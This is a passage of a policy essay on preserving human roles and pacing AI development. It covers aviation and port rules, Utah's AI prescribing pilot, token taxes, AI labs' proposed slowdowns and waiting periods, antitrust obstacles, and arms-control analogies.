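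The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of letting one pilot fly alone while the other rests, and published the results in 2025. The researchers couldn't show that this would be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls in present cockpits. A pilot flying alone might fall asleep or become ill without anyone noticing, and nobody would cross-check her actions. A colleague woken in an emergency would need time to become fully alert. EASA dropped its plan to write rules for the arrangement and turned to cockpit technology that could assist two pilots.

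Aviation regulators have allowed smaller crews before, however. Many airliners once carried a third cockpit crew member, the flight engineer. In 1981, despite objections from the main pilots' union, an American presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new, more automated planes, and the engineer's job gradually disappeared. Crew rules therefore last only until manufacturers prove to regulators that a smaller crew is as safe, which is much harder for a company than persuading its own managers.

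### The dockworkers' contract

American dockworkers protected their jobs by contract. In October 2024, the International Longshoremen's Association closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. In February 2025, its members ratified a new agreement that runs until September 2030 and covers tens of thousands of workers. The agreement bans fully automated terminals and equipment that works without human involvement. Employers can introduce partly automated cranes, but according to press accounts they have to add union jobs alongside them.

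The contract mainly settles who does the work, and a crane operator has little say in where a shipping company sends its cargo. Ports that don't automate also may not lose much business, since the International Transport Forum found in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. On the Pacific coast, a different union accepted automation in its 2008 contract, and terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach have since automated. Both unions could bargain because dockworkers had the power to close the ports.

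### Utah's shrinking review

Utah has agreed in advance to reduce human review of an AI system's prescriptions. Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026 that the state had approved a pilot in which a system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they take effect. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, someone checks only a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of skin treatments.

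Having a physician review a fixed number of cases is a reasonable way to find common mistakes. If the AI makes an error once in 100 patients, there is a 99% chance that it will occur at least once in the first 500. If it makes the error once in 1,000 patients, the chance is only 39%, and the physician would still have to recognise it. That may be an acceptable risk for acne creams, but the same schedule would be dangerous for a drug that could kill one patient in 1,000.

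Utah's pilot program also reverses the burden of proof used in aviation. An airline has to show that one pilot is as safe as two before the second can leave the controls. In Utah, doctors' review shrinks on a schedule unless someone finds a problem. This fits the economic models, in which checking an accurate system soon costs more than it saves. But it lets a company reduce its doctors' role without first showing how many errors they would have caught.

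### Why some rules held

The aviation and port rules share several features that the rules on medical refusals and hiring lack.

| Rule | Can outsiders see a breach? | Who defends the rule? | How could a firm escape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pilots | Yes, because a seat is empty | Pilots' unions | By giving up the route |
| Staff at Atlantic and Gulf ports | Yes, because union members work there | The dockworkers' union | By sending cargo a longer way |
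| A doctor decides medical refusals | Rarely, because a rushed signature looks like a careful one | Doctors' associations and individual patients | Through a plan that the employer funds itself |
| Audits of hiring tools in New York City | Rarely | Applicants who mostly don't know one another | By deciding that its tool isn't covered |

Four cases can't show which feature matters most, and other explanations are possible. A plane crash can kill hundreds of people at once, so passengers may support the two-pilot rule whatever the unions do. Newsom vetoed the truck bills even though anyone could have seen an empty cab and the Teamsters union had campaigned hard for a human operator. Companies could test driverless trucks in Texas instead, and he argued that California's existing regulators could handle safety.

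Pilots and dockworkers were defending jobs that existing rules and contracts already protected, while the Teamsters needed the governor to sign a new requirement for trucks. If this difference matters generally, governments would find it easier to protect a loan officer's role now than to restore it after lenders have automated it.

### What a tax on AI use would charge

A tax could slow automation without anyone having to judge whether a human reviewer was paying attention. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model supports a charge on each automated task, but tax authorities can't easily count tasks. South Korea avoided this problem in 2017 by reducing an existing tax break for investment in automation, which made automation slightly less attractive. The measure is often called the first robot tax, although it didn't tax robots directly.

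*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes taxing tokens instead. A *token* is a chunk of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes, and AI companies already bill many customers by the token. Under a 10% tax, a company would pay the government 10 cents for every $1 it billed for tokens. The tax would fall on final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. The exemption is meant to avoid discouraging investment in AI.

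The exemption removes most of the tax's effect on automation. Lender B buys AI to sell loans, which looks like exempt business use, so the tax wouldn't change its choice between the software and a loan officer. The tax might still replace some of the revenue that governments would lose if people earned less, but it would also make governments more like rentier states. Irwin and colleagues share that worry and want governments to pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens.

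If the tax did cover businesses, it would have to be much higher than 10% to correct over-automation. In the seven-firm example, AI costs 0.30 per task and the right tax is also 0.30, a markup of 100%. If AI became ten times cheaper, other firms would still lose the same amount of sales, so the right tax would still be 0.30, which would then be a markup of 1,000%.

Falling prices also weaken one argument for taxing tokens rather than computing operations. Irwin and colleagues point out that if a more efficient model writes the same website code with half the operations, a tax on operations halves even though the code replaces just as much work, while the number of tokens stays the same. But their token tax is a percentage of the bill, so it would also halve if the price of a token halved. A fixed charge per token would avoid this.

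### How a government would count tokens

An AI company could understate its use by dividing text into fewer tokens, concealing the tokens a model uses for reasoning, or secretly substituting a cheaper model. Languages also differ in how many tokens they need for the same sentence, so a uniform tax per token would charge some speakers more than others.

Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud companies running the models check the reported figures against their own records. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, much as Norway has used standard prices to tax oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's inner workings. The paper rates the token tax as highly auditable but acknowledges that the first two methods are unsolved problems, so only inspection is available now. Companies would resist it to protect their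 trade secrets.

A firm that runs an openly available model on its own computers would escape this system, because no cloud company would see its tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and hardware that can report how it is being used. Regulators might find a large bank's data centre through a register, but small models that run on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

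An AI company couldn't avoid the tax by running its models in another country, because the tax depends on where the customer is billed. A multinational bank might still avoid it by having a foreign subsidiary pay the bill. Innovative firms also tend to move to places with lower taxes, so Irwin and colleagues would exempt small companies and wait to impose the tax until AI profits were very large.

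Retaliation may be a bigger obstacle. The United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax digital services, most of which American companies sell. Canada cancelled its tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues therefore recommend that groups of countries act together, since the EU passed the GDPR and the AI Act despite American opposition.

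### Whether strict or loose rules spread

US states have loosened their rules to attract lenders before. In 1978, the US Supreme Court let national banks charge customers in other states the interest rates allowed in the bank's home state. South Dakota removed its limit on rates, and Citibank moved its credit-card business there in 1981. Delaware attracted other banks with a similar law. States that kept strict limits could do little to protect residents who borrowed from those banks.

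The race was possible because the rule depended on where the bank was located. The GDPR and the AI Act can both apply to a foreign company that serves people in Europe, so moving to South Dakota wouldn't free Lender B from them unless it also gave up its European borrowers. When a large market has strict rules and a company finds it cheaper to make one product for the whole world, the company applies those rules everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the *Brussels effect*.

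This effect probably works better for software than for staffing. A supplier that builds a stop button for European customers may as well include it for everyone. But a lender can easily employ people to review German applications while it automates Brazilian ones. Outside Europe, the AI Act may therefore do more to spread software that lets people overrule AI than to get companies to employ people who do so.

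Countries that copy a strict law can also drop its requirement for human review. Brazil's data protection law, passed in 2018 and modelled on the GDPR, originally let people ask a human to review an automated decision. The government soon removed the word "human", and when Congress tried to restore the requirement in 2019, President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it. Brazilians can still ask for a review, but the law doesn't require a person to carry it out.

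Firms may not need to move if they can persuade lawmakers to relax the rules at home. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have let people appeal to a human, where feasible, when AI had contributed to a decision to refuse them a job or a loan. In 2025, after technology companies objected, the state postponed the law. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, arguing that they hampered American companies in a race with foreign adversaries. The EU said it was delaying the AI Act because standards were missing, a problem a regulator can fix by writing them. The fear of losing to a foreign rival is harder to address with domestic law, because the rival doesn't have to obey it.

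## Agreements among rivals to hold back

A government can try to reach an agreement with a foreign rival that it can't force to obey its laws. Companies can do the same with their competitors when their own government doesn't want to regulate them. The two lenders would both gain from a promise to keep their loan officers, but each would gain more by breaking it while the other kept it.

An agreement among rivals to hold back is more likely to last when there are few parties, they can detect cheating, cheating brings a penalty, and every party does better if all hold back than if none does.

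The longer a breach goes undetected, the larger the penalty has to be. Suppose Lender B automates secretly, and Lender A automates too as soon as it finds out. With the payoffs in the two-lender table, B gains 20 units for each month it goes undetected and loses 10 for each month after that. If A finds out after one month, two months of retaliation cancel B's gain. If A takes a year to find out, B gains 240 units, and retaliation takes two years to cancel them. The threat of retaliation may not deter B if it expects AI to have transformed lending by then.

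### From an employees' letter to a White House accord

In 2026, the companies that build the most advanced AI began to publicly discuss an agreement to hold back. In June, Anthropic became the first of them to call for a way to pause development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026).

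The signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case it became necessary, but they didn't ask for it to start immediately, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI then endorsed the idea as a company, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The letter is also evidence about competitive pressure. Its signatories described an "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They had a reason to blame their rivals for the race, but they were also asking for a way to stop racing.

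On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. Within nine hours, the leaders of the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. None of them had yet said how much they would slow down or how anyone would check that they had.

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for internal controls on models, a separate internal team to test those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee all of it.

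The accord has few parties, and its auditors might notice a breach. But it creates no legal duties or penalties, and none of its four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

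### A waiting period, and a delay of six weeks

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The law would also let the government block a dangerous model.

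Amodei's main proposal for controlling the pace is a waiting period. A company that had built a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve later models for 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. He wants to prevent a chain in which each model builds the next without people understanding what is happening.

Anthropic has also slowed down slightly on its own. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its successors. It has postponed the pretraining of its next model (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial", because leading American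 developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the delay to have very little effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the group's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so the company can presumably use what it learns when training starts. The group expects more from waiting periods:

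| Measure | Delay before AI can do all AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These medians come from wide distributions. The second row is based on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. The delay can exceed 90 days because each new model has to wait in turn.

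Anthropic acted alone, so its delay shows that a leading company can hold back somewhat, but not that rivals can agree to do so. Amodei thinks good examples spread even without an agreement. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. A company that broke a promise could similarly lose many of its researchers. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to set this example, which encourages others to race too.

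Outsiders would struggle to detect a breach of the waiting period, because it would happen on the company's own computers. Evaluators embedded in the company could look for one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that the company has also begun publishing figures on how much of its AI research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests how an inspector might protect trade secrets. Anthropic redacted some material, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they rested partly on that material. Rivals would have to trust such an inspector, since they couldn't check the redacted evidence themselves.

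### Limiting how well a model predicts text

Later on the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would agree on the limits and would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability. Such an agreement needs a measure of capability that every company accepts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested *perplexity* as the measure.

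Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text it hasn't seen. If the model always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as though it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. A better model that gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of this number, called the *loss*, which is about 2.08 for the first model and 1.39 for the second.

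Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an excellent research tool, but he has three objections to basing a limit on it. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, because it ignores the second stage of training, *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Companies could also easily game it. Finally, a limit on loss would push them to do more reinforcement learning instead.

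OpenAI's own figures support the first objection. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that they show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI achieved up to late 2025. Mowshowitz adds that companies' scores aren't directly comparable, because their models divide text into tokens differently. A model with longer tokens has to predict more text each time, so its perplexity is higher even if it predicts the text as a whole equally well. Testing every model on the same secret text and dividing the loss by the number of characters would solve much of this problem.

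Pachocki proposed combining loss with other measurements, so Kaplan's objections mostly concern a limit based on loss alone. Kaplan also published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. Companies usually keep such figures secret because they help competitors, and Mowshowitz had publicly asked Anthropic to release them. The exchange was small, but each company gave its main rival useful information without a contract or a government order.

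### Whether the leaders want to shut out competitors

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The term describes an industry that gets the government to write rules for the industry's benefit. In September, Sacks had also asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026).

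As the two-lender table shows, a company that slows down alone loses ground to those that don't, which answers part of his question. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that he is also partly right, but it is small compared with what the companies say may be necessary.

The charge of regulatory capture is plausible on its face. A small company can afford audits less easily than a large one, and VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) reports that three leading developers asked for strict limits on the same day. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that in June Anthropic called for a pause only days after it had reportedly filed to go public.

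But some details of Amodei's plan don't fit Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. Mowshowitz quotes him asking that states stay free to pass stricter laws, and that companies can still be sued even if they obey the federal law. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want the opposite. The waiting period would also hold back the leaders most, because it covers only significantly more capable models, and 60 to 90 days is long enough for a close rival to catch up. Sacks's criticism applies better to the mandatory audits, though a law could reduce that problem by exempting small developers.

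### When a promise to slow down is illegal

Competition law treats some agreements to hold back as crimes against customers. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, arguing that the leaders' statements of 12 September amounted to an illegal pact that would make subscriptions less valuable. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself and object only to an agreement.

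Public statements by the companies' executives may help the plaintiffs. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that Amodei had written that coordination would need an antitrust waiver, and that Altman had said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. But executives can publicly favour the same policy without promising one another anything. That makes an agreement hard to prove, as it would be in a case against two petrol stations whose pricing programs have separately learned not to undercut each other.

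If the companies did reach an agreement, good intentions might not make it legal. In 1978, the US Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule against its members competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous, and said that this argument should be made to Congress.

A European case shows why courts are suspicious of such agreements. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust. The carmakers had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, but agreed not to compete on doing so. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. Rivals can evidently agree to hold back a technology for years, but this agreement benefited the carmakers and harmed the people who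 breathed the exhaust.

The law also weakens any penalty for cheating, because courts don't enforce illegal agreements and a company that kept its promise couldn't sue one that broke it. AI companies have therefore asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption, a request the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Lawyers still disagree about whether the companies need one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presented its contributors with the view that existing law is already enough to distinguish genuine, narrow safety cooperation from a cartel. That view seems more likely to hold for shared safety tests than for an agreement among companies to limit their pace.

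### Bills that would replace a pact

If Congress imposed a waiting period, the companies wouldn't need an agreement, and antitrust law would no longer stand in the way. The government could also inspect them and fine any that cheated. In September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) found Trump and Congress in no hurry to act. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described them that month:

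- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Only the SAFE AI Act directly addresses the pace of AI development, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. Benjamin Todd expects Claude to be leading Anthropic's research by July 2027, a year earlier.

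An American law would also leave Chinese developers free to continue, and Amodei puts the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. He would protect that lead by restricting exports of advanced chips, and would also seek cooperation with China on safety. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any lead allows. He would have the United States pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

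The choice between these plans depends largely on whether China would hold back if it trusted the United States to do the same, as in the trust dilemma that Roussel and colleagues describe. The White House took a small step towards finding out in September 2026, when it announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

After meeting in Peru on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This one-sentence agreement is the best-known one between the United States and China on AI. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, but Russia has not joined them.

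The statement includes no inspections or penalties, and a breach would be hard to detect because the relevant software runs inside secret command centres. It also doesn't specify whether formal control of the decision is enough, for example when a president has six minutes to accept or reject an AI system's report of an attack.

The statement may last anyway because neither country gains much by cheating. The danger of false alarms gives most governments a reason to keep people in charge whatever their rivals do, so the statement probably changed little.

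### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. They meet under a treaty with more than 120 member countries and decide by consensus, so a single military power can block a result. The members gave a group of experts until the end of 2026 to draft the elements of an agreement. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the UN General Assembly for further talks, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The United States supported that resolution but opposed a similar one in 2025. As of late 2026, no treaty specifically limiting autonomous weapons is in force.

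Even a treaty signed by every major power would be hard to verify. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors enforced the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles. Two Soviet missiles looked identical from outside, but the treaty banned only one. The inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable instrument can show whether a drone will wait for its pilot's approval, and the drone's owner could change that with a software update after the inspectors had left.

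Fujimoto and Benz also point out that private companies lead the development of AI, and that AI changes faster than diplomats negotiate. They think it may be too early for binding limits, and discuss *confidence-building measures*, in which countries share information about their systems without promising to give anything up. Older agreements now offer less to build on. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

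### The ozone layer and the battleships

Two older agreements show how the four conditions can work in practice. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every country eventually joined, and the world has stopped making nearly all the chemicals the treaty covers. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the fleets of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. They halted a battleship-building race for over a decade, but Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits on fleet size lapsed two years later.

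| | Montreal Protocol | Naval treaties |
|---|---|---|
| Few parties | 24 countries signed at first, but a handful of companies made most CFCs | Five naval powers |
| A visible breach | Air samples reveal CFC emissions | A battleship takes years to build, but its owner can understate its weight |
| A penalty | Members restricted trade in CFCs with outsiders | Rivals could only build more ships themselves |
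| A gain from joint restraint | Fewer skin cancers at a modest cost | Lower spending, but Japan's leaders came to value expansion more |

The protocol also addressed an easier problem. American officials calculated that cutting CFCs would be worth the cost to the United States even if no other country did so, and chemical companies could sell substitutes. Richer countries paid poorer ones to switch. In 2018, scientists noticed that emissions of one banned chemical were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted.

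The naval treaty had fewer parties than the ozone treaty but worked less well, so a small number of parties isn't enough. AI companies could also repeat a mistake the naval powers made. The 1922 treaty limited the total tonnage of battleships but only the size of each cruiser, so navies competed to build more cruisers. Kaplan expects a limit on loss to have much the same effect, with companies competing on reinforcement learning instead.

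AI developers have no substitute for more capable AI that would earn them as much. They also can't detect a rival's secret training run by sampling the air, although a large data centre is hard to hide.

### Whether limiting use is harder than limiting development

The developers' proposals all concern how fast companies build more capable AI. They wouldn't stop a lender from replacing its loan officers with an existing model. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz argues that limiting this kind of use is far harder. He writes that people who doubt the world can agree to pause development should doubt even more that it can agree to hold back deployment.

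His argument is strong on all four conditions. Six companies signed the White House accord, but if a quarter of America's roughly six million employers use AI, an agreement on its use would need about 1.5 million parties. Each could gain by delegating slightly more to AI than the others, and the harm each caused would be too small to notice. Breaches would be hard to detect because people can act as "sock puppets" who formally make decisions that an AI system has already made. Penalties would have to apply to firms in every country, or the work would move to countries without them. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, even an agreement among seven firms breaks down.

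The opposing view is that a government can control the suppliers of AI instead of its users. A few companies build the most capable models, one company in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that run them, and one Dutch company makes the machines that print the finest circuits on those chips. A law could, for example, require model suppliers to prevent their models from approving loans without a human decision, and suppliers can already monitor much of what customers do with their models. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Amodei supports, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location.

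Agreements to hold back work better for AI development than for AI use. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips in a few places, so inspectors might find a forbidden training run by counting them. They can't tell from a chip count whether a data centre is being used to refuse loans or read hospital scans. A model supplier can see more of how its model is used, but it can't distinguish a loan officer who reads each file from one who approves 400 a day at a glance. A supplier that sets limits can also lose customers to its rivals, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon.

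Customers can also avoid suppliers by using *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Developers disagree about how dangerous this is. Willison (2026) describes a public statement from July defending such models. Anthropic didn't sign it, but says it has never advocated banning them. Even a worldwide ban on new open-weight models wouldn't remove the copies people already have, and a model several years behind the most advanced ones may be good enough to approve loans.

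Limits on development would still restrain use indirectly, because firms can't hand over decisions that no available model can make well. Mowshowitz's argument is also weaker where a regulator already licenses every user. Airlines don't need a pact to keep two pilots in the cockpit, and lenders wouldn't need one to keep loan officers if a regulator required them. Holding back is hardest for firms that need no licence and for countries that fear falling behind.

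Control through suppliers would also let a few companies, or the government that directs them, influence which decisions everyone else may delegate to AI. Hegseth objected to this kind of control when Anthropic tried to limit the military's use of Claude. A government that used suppliers to protect people's influence over lenders, hospitals and employers would therefore need to give people a way to influence the suppliers.
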